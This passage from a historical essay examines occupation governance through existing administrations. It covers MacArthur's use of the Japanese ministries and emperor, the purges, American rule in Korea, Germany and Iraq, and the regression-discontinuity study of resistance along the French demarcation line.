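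The argument also does not apply to what Vichy did without being asked. In June 1941 the government ordered a census of Jews in the unoccupied zone, where German ordinances did not apply. The prefectures still had the lists when German police entered the zone in November 1942.

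## Japan after 1945: the emperor and the civil service

On 17 September 1945, two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, General MacArthur announced that by using the existing Japanese government he expected to manage with about 200,000 men within six months. In his *Statement Issued by the Supreme Commander, Allied Forces in Japan* (1945), he said that a military government might have needed "several million troops", because the Americans would have had to replace hundreds of thousands of Japanese in professional and lower posts. He made a similar argument the following January to protect the emperor from prosecution, and both times he was defending a course he had already chosen.

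### Two estimates by an interested commander

MacArthur made his September estimate while American newspapers were accusing him of being soft on Japan. Finn (1992), in *Winners in Peace*, describes a complaint in the New York Times of 14 September that the emperor had become a kind of junior partner in the occupation. In his statement three days later, MacArthur answered such critics by saying that the policy would bring American soldiers home.

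MacArthur's public estimate of 200,000 troops for the occupation alarmed Washington. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, warned in *The Chief of Staff (Marshall) to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945) that such statements endangered conscription and the American position in the Far East. He said he had twice asked MacArthur how many troops were needed across the Pacific and had received no answer. MacArthur apologised in *General of the Army Douglas MacArthur to the Chief of Staff (Marshall)* (1945), calling the figure a "personal estimate" given under heavy pressure from the press. He said the reply Marshall wanted was now on its way, and had been delayed while his staff waited for detailed computations from Manila.

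MacArthur's lower number turned out to be about right, though nobody tested the higher one. By Finn's count, the two American armies in Japan began with about 460,000 men, fell to about 200,000 by the end of 1945 and had 117,580 three years later, including a small British Commonwealth force. The number of troops needed also depended on how much the Americans wanted to change Japan. George Sansom, a British diplomat and historian of Japan, had thought a few reforms would be enough. British officials who shared his views suggested holding some key points and controlling Japan's trade and foreign relations from outside, which would have taken far fewer men than either of MacArthur's options.

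The January estimate had a more specific purpose. On 29 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told MacArthur that the emperor, Hirohito, was not immune from trial as a war criminal. They wrote that the question of trying him would come up once the occupation could "proceed satisfactorily without him", according to the transcript in dancept1's *General MacArthur's report, concerning exemption of the Emperor from War Criminals* (2021). They asked MacArthur to collect evidence in secret. Because MacArthur wanted to keep the emperor, he now had a strong reason to report that the occupation could not do without Hirohito. Three days before the cable, he had told a Japanese admiral that he had no thought of changing the emperor's position.

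On 21 January 1946 Australia's representative on the United Nations War Crimes Commission proposed charging Hirohito. Four days later MacArthur replied to Washington that he had found no evidence against the emperor, as the National Diet Library's *Telegram, MacArthur to Eisenhower* (2003) summarises it. He predicted that an indictment would start a cycle of revenge that might last for centuries. He warned that the United States might then need a million troops for an indefinite number of years, and perhaps several hundred thousand imported civil servants. He made no formal recommendation, but the army was demobilising as fast as it could find ships, so his estimate was itself a strong argument against indictment.

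In the National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito*, Richard Frank, a specialist on the Pacific war, calls the telegram a "whitewash" and says that the investigation behind it never took place. Finn, who served in the occupation as a young diplomat and is more sympathetic to MacArthur, calls it "overdrawn". MacArthur's two troop estimates are also hard to reconcile. In September he thought that running Japan without its government might take several million troops, but in January he thought a million might be enough, even during a national vendetta. The estimates are better evidence of what he wanted Washington to believe than of what direct rule would have required.

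### What the emperor gave and received

The events of August 1945 are much better evidence of the emperor's value. Japan's war council and cabinet were deadlocked over surrender, and he settled the matter himself. On 15 August he announced the decision on the radio, the first time most Japanese had heard his voice, and the next day he ordered his forces to cease fire. The new cabinet feared that army units would fight on. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946) counted 2.5 million combat-equipped troops in the home islands alone. Yet after a few tense days the armed forces obeyed throughout the empire. When MacArthur landed near Tokyo on 30 August, Finn writes, only 4,200 American soldiers were in the area.

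The Japanese then disarmed themselves under American orders. On 16 October MacArthur announced that about seven million men had laid down their weapons without a shot being fired. No occupier could have disarmed them so quickly by force.

Hirohito did all of this without a promise about his own future, as the Americans had said only that his authority would be subject to the Supreme Commander. By the time MacArthur told Washington that the emperor was indispensable, Hirohito had already performed his most valuable service and could not withdraw it. He could still offer legitimacy. Japanese officials could carry out American orders while serving the same sovereign as before, much as French officials had been able to serve Pétain. On New Year's Day 1946, he declared that his tie to the people did not rest on a false idea that he was divine. An American officer had drafted the central passage.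 Foreigners attached more importance to the declaration than the Japanese did, and the Japanese press gave it only routine coverage.

In return, the emperor kept his throne and never stood trial. In April 1946, the American directive on war criminals barred any action against him without a special order, as Acheson (1946) told American diplomats. The prosecutors at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal then voted, on instructions from their governments, to leave him out of the indictment. He lost his political powers and the supreme command of the armed forces. He also had to keep helping the occupation. An April 1946 policy paper from Washington (U.S. State Department, 1946) advised MacArthur to influence him to "continue voluntarily" to show his people that he was an ordinary human being, for instance by mixing more freely with them. He was less free to refuse than "voluntarily" suggests, since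 a special order could still have allowed action against him.

MacArthur justified the bargain by describing Hirohito as a ventriloquist's dummy who had neither begun the war nor stopped it. Finn points to later evidence that the emperor knew in advance of the plan to attack Hawaii and made suggestions about how to carry it out. MacArthur's description also fits poorly with August 1945, when Hirohito broke a deadlock among his advisers over surrender.

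### How an order travelled

An order on school textbooks, for example, began in SCAP's education section. Headquarters issued it as a numbered instruction, or SCAPIN, and sent it to the Central Liaison Office, which the Japanese had set up in August 1945 at MacArthur's request. Its staff were largely diplomats who no longer had embassies to work in. The office passed the order to the responsible ministry, which turned it into Japanese regulations and sent them to the prefectures. Governors and their staff then applied the regulations in the schools. SCAP issued about 6,000 SCAPINs in eighty months, most of them on small matters.

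SCAP's orders needed a basis in Japanese law, so an imperial ordinance of 20 September 1945 gave the government blanket authority to carry them out and to punish Japanese who disobeyed. As a result, people who broke occupation rules usually dealt with Japanese police, who enforced those rules as domestic decrees.

American teams in the prefectures mainly observed and reported on how the orders were carried out. They belonged to the Eighth Army, not to the SCAP sections that wrote the orders. There were initially 53 teams, averaging about fifty people each. With the headquarters staff, which peaked at some 5,000, that made fewer than 8,000 supervisors for a country of 72 million, or roughly one for every 9,000 inhabitants. The troops in their barracks made the supervisors' authority credible but did little of the governing.

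A staff this small could not check much. Finn writes that many local teams lacked qualified people and knew little about what Tokyo was doing. Only two of MacArthur's section chiefs had spent much time in Japan before the war. Headquarters also depended on the ministries for its facts. When Japanese officials asked for more than four million tons of food in October 1945, SCAP disputed their statistics, and Yoshida Shigeru, the foreign minister, admitted to MacArthur that the numbers were bad.

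From 1946 the Government Section, which handled political reform, largely stopped writing orders. Its chief, General Courtney Whitney, preferred advice and pressure in private meetings. This made reforms look Japanese, much as Lugard's Residents had wanted an emir to issue British policy as his own. It also left the other Allies, who had won the right to review MacArthur's directives through a commission in Washington, with few documents to object to.

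Japan paid for most of the occupation. Its government covered housing and supplies, which Finn says cost more than $4 billion, about twice what Japan received in American economic aid.

### Using a government without supporting it

Washington's policy was to use Japan's government without supporting it, even against a popular uprising. If the Japanese people rose against their government to make it less authoritarian, MacArthur was to intervene only to protect his troops and the aims of the occupation. Finn reports that this shocked MacArthur because it came close to inviting violence. Japanese officials understood the policy. In an explanation dated 30 September 1945, which the National Diet Library describes, the Foreign Ministry concluded that Washington had guaranteed nothing, not even the throne. The ministry hoped that Japan would reform itself "voluntarily" to avoid outside pressure.

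Japanese officials had already seen how close direct rule was. The day after the surrender ceremony, Foreign Minister Shigemitsu Mamoru rushed to see MacArthur, who had signed three proclamations that would have given him all government powers, set up military courts and made occupation currency legal tender. Shigemitsu promised that the government would issue whatever orders MacArthur required, and said that the Americans could always act directly if they were dissatisfied with its work. MacArthur shelved the proclamations. In a message published by the U.S. State Department (1945), Washington confirmed the arrangement, allowed MacArthur to enforce his orders with troops, and denied that the surrender terms were a contract with Japan.

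No cabinet could count on American backing. On 29 September 1945 MacArthur told the prime minister, Prince Higashikuni, that he saw no reason for a change of government. Five days later he ordered Japan to free its political prisoners, abolish its secret police and dismiss the home minister, and the cabinet resigned. In January 1946 he ordered a purge that affected half the ministers in the next cabinet, under Baron Shidehara Kijuro, and it too considered resigning. MacArthur said that if it did, he might have to take over the administration himself, and that he would not let Shidehara form another cabinet even if the emperor agreed. The cabinet stayed in office, but Shidehara had to replace some ministers.

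Vichy's leaders had also feared that Germany would replace them, but Germany needed French police more than it admitted. MacArthur needed the Japanese ministries just as much. By his own account, taking over the administration might have required millions of men he did not have. Shidehara might have tested the threat of replacement, but he had more to lose than his job, because the future of the throne was still undecided.

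### Whom the purge removed

The purge orders of 4 January 1946 barred people from public office based on positions they had held between 1931 and 1945. The categories included war crimes suspects, military officers, influential members of nationalist societies and of the wartime political association, officials of companies that had developed Japan's empire, and other active supporters of militarism. More than 2.3 million people filled in questionnaires, which Japanese boards screened under SCAP's monitoring. People received no hearing and could appeal only after losing their posts.

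Hans Baerwald, a political scientist, helped run the purge while working in the Government Section (The Washington Note, *Hans Baerwald and the Purge of Japanese Leaders*). He later wrote its standard history, *The Purge of Japanese Leaders under the Occupation* (1959), which breaks the total down as follows.

| Category | People purged | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 167,035 | 79.4% |
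| Politicians | 34,892 | 16.6% |
| Ultranationalists | 3,438 | 1.6% |
| Business leaders | 1,898 | 0.9% |
| Bureaucrats | 1,809 | 0.9% |
| Press and other media | 1,216 | 0.6% |
| Total | 210,288 | 100% |

Bureaucrats made up less than 1% of those purged. Most of the others were officers of the disbanded armed forces, so barring them did not disrupt any ministry. So many officers were purged partly because MacArthur's chief of staff extended the purge to all of them, while the drafters had considered including only the higher ranks. Career officials largely escaped because the purge categories covered leaders and members of particular organisations, and a section head in the finance or agriculture ministry was usually neither. SCAP also needed these officials to send out the questionnaires.

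Other parts of the state fared worse. The October order had removed 4,800 members of the special thought police. In the schools, nearly 116,000 teachers and officials resigned before a separate screening began, and almost 6,000 more left or lost their posts afterwards. The purge hit politicians hardest, expelling more than 80 per cent of the members of the Diet, Japan's parliament. TIME's *Japan* (1946) reported that Shidehara then filled the gaps in his cabinet with "veteran conservatives and bureaucrats".

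Neither side wanted to be blamed for the removals. MacArthur told Yoshida that the prime minister could disclaim responsibility because SCAP had ordered them. But in February a SCAP spokesman told reporters that the Japanese government was going far beyond what the orders required. Whitney saw how awkward this was for ministers who had just done as he asked, and insisted on approving all such statements in future.

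### Delay, dilution and the constitution

Japanese officials could not refuse an order, but they could carry it out slowly or narrowly. After the October directive, Yoshida tried to lift the law against subversive thought for everyone except communists, but SCAP did not allow it. In December, according to the Evening Post's *MacArthur's Decision* (1945), former military policemen were slipping into the civil police, where officials were looking after old friends. The same report put rice deliveries at 11 per cent of the assessment, though it did not establish whether officials, farmers or a poor harvest were to blame.

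The land reform shows how a ministry could agree with the occupier's aim and still stop well short of it. Before SCAP ordered a land reform law, the cabinet had begun work on one to let tenant farmers buy their fields. But its version allowed absentee landlords to keep up to 12.25 acres, when the average farm plot was about 2.4 acres. SCAP suspended part of the law and demanded a more thorough plan, which had to wait for a new government after the election of April 1946.

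SCAP could not always tell resistance from confusion, which is another instance of the principal-agent problem. Whitney seems to have learned about this from the purge. He advised MacArthur not to blame Japanese delays on unwillingness until the Americans had made sure that the officials understood the instruction. Finn says that Whitney's own staff had trouble remembering this and kept complaining of resistance.

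Some officials did more than obedience required because they already wanted the occupiers' reforms. A group of them had worked on labour and welfare before the war and had long wanted legal protection for trade unions. They played a key part in drafting the union law that the Diet passed in December 1945. Dutch civil servants at the Ministry of Social Affairs had similarly used the German occupation to enact plans that their own governments had shelved.

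SCAP found too few such people in the cabinet to reform the constitution. MacArthur had told Shidehara in October 1945 that Japan would have to liberalise its 1889 constitution, and a committee under the minister Matsumoto Joji set to work. On 1 February 1946 the newspaper Mainichi published what it said was the committee's plan, which left sovereignty with the emperor. The government called it one member's working paper, but Whitney told MacArthur that it was extremely conservative, and on 3 February MacArthur ordered his own staff to write a constitution.

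Whitney assembled the drafters on 4 February and told them they were now a constitutional convention. Twenty-seven people took part, including secretaries. Some were lawyers, but none specialised in constitutions. They finished in seven days. The draft made the emperor a symbol of the state, gave power to an elected parliament, listed thirty-one rights and renounced war. Whitney intended to tell the Japanese that only a constitution well to the left of their own could save the emperor. He also told his staff that he could use "not merely the threat of force, but force itself".

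The cabinet accepted the draft with minor changes and published it on 6 March. SCAP presented it abroad as joint work. Washington had its own principal-agent problem with MacArthur. Officials there had advised him to impose reforms only as a last resort, because the Japanese would value imposed reforms less, but they learned of the draft from the newspapers. MacArthur and Whitney had kept it from the State Department's representative in Tokyo, partly because they feared that the Allied commission would soon restrict their freedom to act.

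The Americans wrote Japan's new constitution themselves because the ministries would not write the one they wanted. They still needed Japanese politicians to adopt it and Japanese officials to apply it. The constitution took effect in May 1947, and Japan had not amended it when Finn published his history in 1992. The Japanese public evidently liked it more than the Matsumoto committee had.

### The long-run costs

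The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), and the historian John Dower, in *Embracing Defeat* (1999), argue that the occupation left Japan's bureaucracy stronger than it had found it. The Americans abolished the armed forces, broke up the great business combines and purged most of parliament, removing most of the economic ministries' rivals within about two years. They left the ministries in place and gave them the job of running a ruined economy.

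Hatoyama Ichiro led his party to first place in the April 1946 election, but SCAP purged him before he could become prime minister, and the job went to Yoshida, a retired diplomat. *Occupation Authorities, the Hatoyama Purge* traces the choice to American wartime planning, in which officials had assessed individual Japanese leaders and their possible postwar roles. Yoshida governed for about two-thirds of the occupation.

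The occupation was only partly responsible for this. Government control of industry had already become general practice during the war, and Japan was so short of food, coal and foreign currency that any government would have needed officials to ration them. But SCAP could have purged senior officials in the economic ministries as thoroughly as it purged politicians. It chose not to, for the same reason it had kept them in the first place.

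Another drawback of sparing the emperor, in whose name Japan had fought, was that people below him could more easily deny their own responsibility for the war. Frank argues in the National WWII Museum's article that entirely sparing him distorted both Japanese politics and Japan's relations with the Asian countries it had attacked. Kishi Nobusuke, a career official who had sat in the cabinet that declared war on the United States, spent about three years in prison as a suspect, never stood trial and became prime minister in 1957. The bargain also harmed the people of China, Korea and the Philippines, who had little say in it.

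Frank still defends the decision as it stood in 1945. The United States had few administrators who could speak Japanese, its voters wanted their soldiers back, and Japan faced a famine that might have killed millions. He thinks the emperor helped to keep order during the food crisis, although American shipments prevented mass starvation. In his view, MacArthur should have kept Hirohito on the throne until these dangers had passed, then made him abdicate and accept responsibility. That seems better than what MacArthur did, since the emperor was least necessary once the army had gone and the new constitution was in force. With Hirohito's son as emperor, the reforms might also have continued to benefit from the throne's authority.

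The MacArthur Memorial's *Occupation of Japan (1945-1952) Primary Resources* says that people today regard the occupation as the most successful in history. The memorial exists to honour MacArthur, who ran the occupation, but the main facts support this view. Japan disarmed, held free elections and did not rise against the Americans. It is harder to say whether direct rule would have done worse. Okinawa is a closer comparison than Germany, where the Allies governed directly at first.

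### Okinawa

American forces took Okinawa, the largest of the Ryukyu Islands, in June 1945 after a battle that killed roughly a quarter of its civilians. The prefectural government collapsed during the fighting, and its governor died. The Americans suspended Japanese authority and put the survivors in camps under military officers. They had no ministry to work through and no emperor to endorse their orders, because they had cut the islands off from Tokyo.

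Japan regained its independence in April 1952, but the United States ruled Okinawa directly until 1972. In the 1950s it took farmland there for bases, sometimes by force, and mass protests followed. A mainland landowner with a grievance could ask a Japanese ministry or member of parliament to bargain for him, but Okinawans had to go to the American administration that had made the decision.

Okinawa shows that direct rule was difficult to sustain even on a small island. Within months of landing, the Americans had appointed a council of Okinawans to advise them, and in 1952 they set up an Okinawan government with its own legislature and courts. They kept the power to veto its laws and chose its chief executive until 1968. The comparison does not settle how hard direct rule would have been in Tokyo. Okinawa had well under a million people and was crowded with troops whom the United States wanted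 there for its own military reasons, so it cannot be used to check MacArthur's figure of several million. The bases would also have caused resentment under any form of government.

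## Korea, Germany and Iraq: removing officials or keeping the wrong ones

General MacArthur's command also covered the southern half of Korea, and in September 1945 the Americans tried to govern it through its existing officials too, but the attempt lasted less than a week. In Germany, and much later in Iraq, American occupiers instead dismissed officials on a large scale. If Japan was easy to govern because its administration stayed in place, then keeping the administration should have worked in Korea, and removing it should have caused trouble in Germany and Iraq.

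### Southern Korea

Japan had ruled Korea as a colony since 1910, with many Koreans working under Japanese superiors. Before the Americans landed, the Japanese army in Korea warned them by telegram about communist agitators. According to *Displaced Peoples and the Continued Legacy of the Pacific War*, the American commander, General John Hodge, replied that the army should keep order and preserve the machinery of government until he arrived. He landed on 8 September and announced the next day that the Japanese governor-general, Abe Nobuyuki, and his staff would stay on for the time being. In a newspaper report on Papers Past, Hodge said that Abe "simply will take my orders" and that using the Japanese machinery was "the most efficient way of operating now".

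MacArthur gave much the same reason for keeping the ministries in Tokyo. But the civil servants there were governing their own country, whereas Abe's officials represented a foreign power whose rule Koreans thought had just ended. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State to President Truman*, Acheson (1945) reported a "very unfavorable reaction" in both Korea and the United States. The Evening Post's *Replacement Plan* (1945) reported that by 11 September MacArthur had ordered Hodge to replace the Japanese as soon as he safely could, and that the State Department was denying it had known of the decision to keep them.

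In Washington, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee drafted a list of officials to remove at once: Abe, his bureau chiefs, the provincial governors and the provincial police chiefs. The draft also called for removing "collaborationist Korean administrators" as rapidly as possible. An American general became governor-general on 12 September. *A Policy of Amateurism* dates the removal of all Japanese officials to 14 September, although Hodge kept some as advisers.

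Many of the Korean officials stayed, above all in the police. About 90 per cent of Korean policemen had abandoned their posts within days of Japan's surrender, though, so Hodge did not inherit a working force, according to Lawson's *The “Pro-Japanese” Police in Early Post-Liberation South Korea 1945-1950*. They had reason to be afraid. Kang's *Colonial Legacies and the Struggle for Social Membership in a National Community* (2011) reports that in the first days after liberation Koreans attacked 35 Japanese and more than 200 fellow Koreans, mostly policemen and township officials.

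The Americans brought these policemen back. Colonel William Maglin, the first director of the national police, reasoned that if they had done a good job for the Japanese, "they would do a good job for us" (quoted in Kuzmarov 2012, *Police Training, “Nation-Building,” and Political Repression in Postcolonial South Korea*). An American survey from late 1946, which Lawson reprints, lists 1,157 officers from sergeant upwards, of whom 949 (82 per cent) had served in the colonial police. Kang gives a similar share for the whole force, but the survey does not cover ordinary patrolmen, who made up most of the force's roughly 20,000 members.

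Hodge had another administration available. By the end of August the Korean independence movement had 145 local branches, and most of them became people's committees, which kept order, collected taxes and took over Japanese property. Former colonial officials led some of these committees. Kang infers that Koreans mainly rejected people who had worked for Japan and profited at their neighbours' expense. In the north, Soviet forces worked through the committees, but Hodge considered them communist. His troops dissolved them, in some places by arriving in armoured vehicles and arresting members. In an interview quoted in *Liberation Deferred* (Lee, 2025), an American who served in the south-west recalled that the effect was "to continue the Japanese structure".

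In January 1946 the military government also revived Japan's wartime compulsory rice collection, and the police enforced it. The first collection brought in only 13.6 per cent of the target. That autumn a railway strike grew into uprisings across the south involving about two million people. Participants killed more than 200 policemen, some with great cruelty, but attacked no American officials.

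Kang attributes this choice of targets to what the policemen and officials had done under Japan. Hunger was clearly a cause too, and any police force that seized rice in a famine year would have been unpopular. But one witness in the city of Taegu, whom Kang interviewed in 2008, remembered a crowd that found rice, sugar and cloth in an official's house and piled them in the street instead of taking them home. This suggests people were angry about who held office as well as about the shortage.

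The police were useful to Hodge because they drew anger that his own policies had partly caused. They also depended on American protection, which made them unlikely to change sides but not easy to supervise. One police adviser said that Korean officials in his province had not brought the Americans "one problem of police administration" to discuss. The Americans had left themselves no other police force to rely on. Kuzmarov writes that when Captain Richard Robinson investigated police brutality in 1946 and urged Hodge to remove former colonial lieutenants, Hodge's deputy threatened him with a court martial.

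### The American zone of Germany

In Germany the Allies had no central government to supervise, partly by their own choice. Admiral Karl Dönitz, Hitler's chosen successor, led a small government in the northern town of Flensburg for about three weeks. The Allies used it to help disarm German forces and then arrested its members on 23 May 1945. On 5 June the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and France assumed supreme authority, each in its own zone. Eisenhower's *Proclamation No. 1* (reprinted 1947) required everyone in the American zone to obey the military government "immediately and without question".

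American detachments moved into the towns and counties and appointed mayors and county heads. In the autumn the military government created state governments for Bavaria, Greater Hesse and Württemberg-Baden. Germans therefore still did most of the daily work of government, and the American zone combined direct rule at the top with something close to indirect rule at the local level.

Denazification, the removal of Nazis from positions of influence, deprived those town halls of much of their staff. Washington's directive required the dismissal of everyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi. From July 1945 this included anyone who had joined the party before May 1937, when the pressure on civil servants to join became much stronger. American officers often dismissed more people than the rules required, because leaving a Nazi in office looked worse than losing a competent clerk. The first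 American governor of Marburg wrote that he had removed three-quarters of its officials, not counting clerks and labourers. By the end of the winter, about 42 per cent of the zone's public officials had lost their posts. In Japan, by contrast, the American purge hardly touched the civil service.

The Allies also interned more than 400,000 Germans across all four zones between 1945 and 1950 without reviewing each case, according to the AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin. German History in Documents and Images says denazification was generally harshest in the American zone, but that the zones kept their records too differently for close comparison.

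The dismissals soon hampered local administration. The historian Rebecca Boehling, in an essay for the research institute AICGS (2011), describes a dispute within the military government. Some officers and their German appointees wanted to get the country "going again" and saw each dismissal as an obstacle. Others thought democracy required a purge, whatever its effect on the economy. An officer responsible for a town's water supply had reason to join the first group if the engineers who understood the pipes had been party members.

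In March 1946 the Americans handed most of the work of denazification to German tribunals. Every adult in the American zone had to complete a questionnaire, which left 545 tribunals with a staff of 22,000 to process about 13 million forms. The tribunals tended to take simple cases first and reached many serious offenders only after standards had softened. They classed most of the people they tried as "followers", who usually paid a fine and could then return to work. *Die Mitläuferfabrik* ("The Follower Factory"), a 1982 study by the historian Lutz Niethammer, describes the system in Bavaria.

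By then the United States cared more about Germany's economic strength against the Soviet Union, as Stadtgeschichte Linz's *De-nazification in Bavaria* explains, and the planned replacement of the civil service elite never happened. A West German law of 1951 required public employers to reserve a fifth of their posts for officials who had lost theirs at the end of the war. That year, according to Tony Judt's *Postwar* (2005), former Nazis made up 94 per cent of Bavaria's judges and prosecutors, 77 per cent of its finance ministry employees and 60 per cent of the civil servants in its agriculture ministry.

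These percentages show that past party membership was no longer a barrier. They do not show how many dismissed officials got their own jobs back, because they include people who had never lost their posts and former party members who were hired later. The Local reported that former members of the SA, Hitler's private militia, reached 45 per cent of the federal interior ministry's staff in 1961. In its East German counterpart, 14 per cent of employees were former Nazis, so East Germany's communist rulers were evidently able to run a ministry with far fewer of them.

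### Iraq

The United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003 and governed Iraq through the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), led by the American diplomat L. Paul Bremer. On 16 May, the CPA issued Bremer's first order, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), which dissolved Saddam's ruling Baath party and cited the danger of leaving party networks inside the administration. The CPA dealt with this problem of hidden loyalty by removing whole categories of people.

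The order removed two groups, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. It dismissed anyone in the party's top four ranks from any public job and banned them from holding another. It also removed full party members of any rank from the top three layers of management in every public body, including hospitals and universities.

Two estimates of the number affected differ by a factor of five, and both come from men who had an interest in a low number. Bremer, in his memoir *My Year in Iraq* (2006), expected the order to apply to about 20,000 people. Ali al-Lami, a member of the Iraqi commission that later ran the purge, put the figure at no more than 100,000 in an interview translated in *De-Baathification Statistics* (Cole, 2005). He said 80 per cent of them had held only the lowest of the banned ranks and could return as ordinary civil servants, but not as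 managers.

The ministries were already struggling when they lost their senior staff. Looters had wrecked 17 of the 23 ministry buildings in Baghdad, and RAND's *Occupying Iraq* describes a state that had almost no money and had lost much of its police force. A professor of medicine who lost his post told Dawn that universities had ordered about 2,000 senior staff to stay at home. The looting, the lack of money and the dismissals all came within weeks of each other, so nobody can say how much of the later disorder in the ministries was due to Order 1 alone.

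The CPA allowed exceptions, such as for officials who were indispensable or had joined the party to keep a job. Some occupation officers wanted more leeway. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a senior British official reported in June that a general in the south thought he could "work quietly to achieve the flexibility he needs". But at a meeting with Bremer on 16 May, some Iraqi politicians asked him to extend the purge to the army, the media and private companies founded under Saddam.

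In September 2003 the Governing Council, a body of Iraqi leaders appointed by the CPA, declared its own commission in charge of de-Baathification without consulting the CPA. According to the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Debaathification Regulations* (2004), the CPA had few good options left and handed over its authority in November. Many of the council's members had opposed Saddam for decades, so these intermediaries wanted to punish former Baathists more than the CPA did. The CPA softened the policy in April 2004. An analyst quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations later estimated that about 9,000 people disqualified by Bremer's original orders were working in the defence and interior ministries and the intelligence services.

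Order 2, of 23 May 2003, dissolved the armed forces and the ministries of defence, information and military affairs. It left the interior ministry and the police in place. Dawn reported that day that 400,000 people had lost their jobs. Existing pensions continued, except for senior party members, and former soldiers could apply to join a new army.

Bremer (2007) argues in *How I Didn't Dismantle Iraq's Army* that he had no army to dissolve, because it "had simply dissolved" by the time Baghdad fell on 9 April. He cites General John Abizaid, who reported eight days later that no organised Iraqi units remained and who favoured building a new force open to vetted members of the old one. RAND agrees that the army had deserted en masse, and a witness told the Iraq Inquiry that Iraqis had torn apart what was left of the army's infrastructure. The inquiry also quotes another RAND study, which found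 that officials in Washington had decided to dissolve the army in early May, before Bremer left for Baghdad.

Bremer is right that the units had gone. But soldiers who had gone home may still have expected to be paid and called back, and Order 2 ended that expectation. Colonel Paul Hughes, an American officer in Baghdad, had been talking to Iraqi officers who said they could supply the names of more than 100,000 men willing to register for payments. Former soldiers protested in June, and the CPA then agreed to pay most of them a monthly stipend. The main disagreement is about whether the Americans could have recalled enough of the army to be useful. Bremer's side argues that they could not, because the bases were ruined and Shiite conscripts would not have returned to serve under Sunni officers.

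ADST's *De-Baathification and Dismantling the Iraqi Army* (2016) notes that many observers blame Order 2 for fuelling the insurgency. This is plausible, because the order left trained men without work or status, and an occupier has little hold over someone whose job it has already taken. Former officers did later hold senior posts in insurgent groups, including Islamic State. But some of them would have fought a foreign army anyway, and the invasion also ended the political dominance of Iraq's Sunni minority and left arms depots unguarded. Historians cannot measure the orders' effect because no one has counted how many insurgents lost posts because of them, or how many of those would otherwise have stayed at home.

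### Comparing the cases

Korea and Japan make the closest comparison, because the same commander tried the same method in the same month. Korea had a strong administrative state, which should have favoured indirect rule if Gerring and his co-authors are right. But Abe's officials failed within days, because their authority had come from Japan and ended with Japan's defeat. A working administration is therefore not enough if the people it governs regard it as another country's. The comparison does not show how much this mattered over the following years, when southern Korea also faced hunger, partition and a struggle between left and right that mainland Japan largely escaped.

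Mass dismissal does not by itself produce an insurgency, so it cannot fully explain the one in Iraq. The Americans dismissed a larger share of officials in Germany and disbanded a much larger army in Japan, and no serious revolt followed in either country. Dismissals may lead to insurgency where the occupier is weak. In the summer of 1945 the United States had well over a million soldiers in its German zone for about 17 million people, compared with about 150,000 in Iraq for 25 million. But Germany had also suffered a total defeat, and Germans feared the Soviet Union more than the Americans. Three countries are too few to show how much each of these causes mattered, though they can disprove a universal rule.

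In all three countries the Americans ended up relying on people they had been instructed to remove. Washington wanted collaborationist administrators out of Korea, active Nazis out of German offices and senior Baathists out of Iraqi ministries, but it had not prepared enough replacements for any of them. An administration can be purged much faster than a new one can be trained. The communists in East Germany came closer to replacing the old officials because they had a disciplined party to draw on and were willing to put loyalty ahead of experience.

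## Did native government reduce resistance? The French demarcation line study

The line that divided France in 1940 ran between neighbouring villages, so it allows a much closer comparison than that of Japan with Korea, Germany or Iraq. Two political scientists used it to test whether people resist less when an occupier leaves them under a government of their own. Two others replied that the test was unsound because of where the Germans had drawn the line.

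### Why a plain comparison misleads

Denmark kept its cabinet and saw little sabotage in the first years of the war, while Poland had no native government and a large underground army. But Germany let the Danish government stay partly because it expected little trouble there. Occupiers tend to hand over authority where people already seem likely to obey. Such places would probably have been calmer under any form of rule, so the comparison doesn't show that the Danes were quiet because they kept their own government.

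Resistance can also change the form of rule. In Denmark, the Germans imposed harsher rule after the strikes of August 1943. Someone who saw only that unrest and harsher rule went together could easily conclude that the harsher rule caused the unrest. Social scientists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that the supposed cause depends partly on the outcome it is meant to explain.

If an occupier chose half of the villages at random and gave them a native government, any later difference in resistance would be due to the government or to chance. No occupier has done this, so researchers look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history assigned places to one form of government or another almost at random.

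Ferwerda and Miller argued in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule* (2014) that the demarcation line was such an accident. The Germans had reasons for occupying the north and west of France, but on this view, which of two neighbouring communes ended up on the German side depended on chance. (A commune is the smallest unit of French local government, often a single village.) Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site, also calls the route abstract and arbitrary. It cut through communes, fields and woods, and the Germans altered it locally to suit their needs or whims.

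### How regression discontinuity works

Ferwerda and Miller used a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a school gives extra lessons to every pupil who scores below 50 in a test. Comparing all the pupils who had lessons with all those who did not would make the lessons look harmful, because the weaker pupils took them. But pupils who scored 49 and 51 are nearly alike except for the lessons. So the researcher fits one line to the later results of pupils who scored below 50 and another to the results of those who scored above it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. In the French study, distance from the demarcation line takes the place of the test score.

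The method requires everything else that affects pupils' results to change gradually around the cutoff, though the pupils on either side do not have to be identical. If the pupils below 50 also moved to a different teacher, the gap would reflect both the lessons and the teacher, and more data would not separate the two effects.

Researchers must also choose a bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which they include cases. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (Stommes, Aronow and Sävje, 2021) describes the trade-off. Cases very close to the cutoff are the most comparable, but there are few of them, so the estimate is imprecise. A wider bandwidth improves precision by adding cases, but they are less comparable. A regression discontinuity study may therefore need far more data than a randomised experiment to reach the same accuracy.

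### The gap in sabotage

Ferwerda and Miller studied four departments that the line crossed: Charente and Vienne in the west, Cher in the centre and Saône-et-Loire in the east. In each commune they counted incidents of sabotage and of "fighting", which meant armed attacks by the Resistance on German personnel and their collaborators. They left out 119 communes that the line cut in two, because they could not tell which side an event there had happened on. This left 839 communes on the German side and 590 on the Vichy side. They repeated their tests at bandwidths from 10 to 25 kilometres.

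They concluded that devolution, Germany's transfer of authority to Vichy, had significantly lowered resistance. In their data, communes within 10 kilometres of the line averaged 1.02 sabotage events each on the German side and 0.40 on the Vichy side. These are simple averages calculated from figures that their critics later published, whereas the study's method estimates the gap at the line itself.

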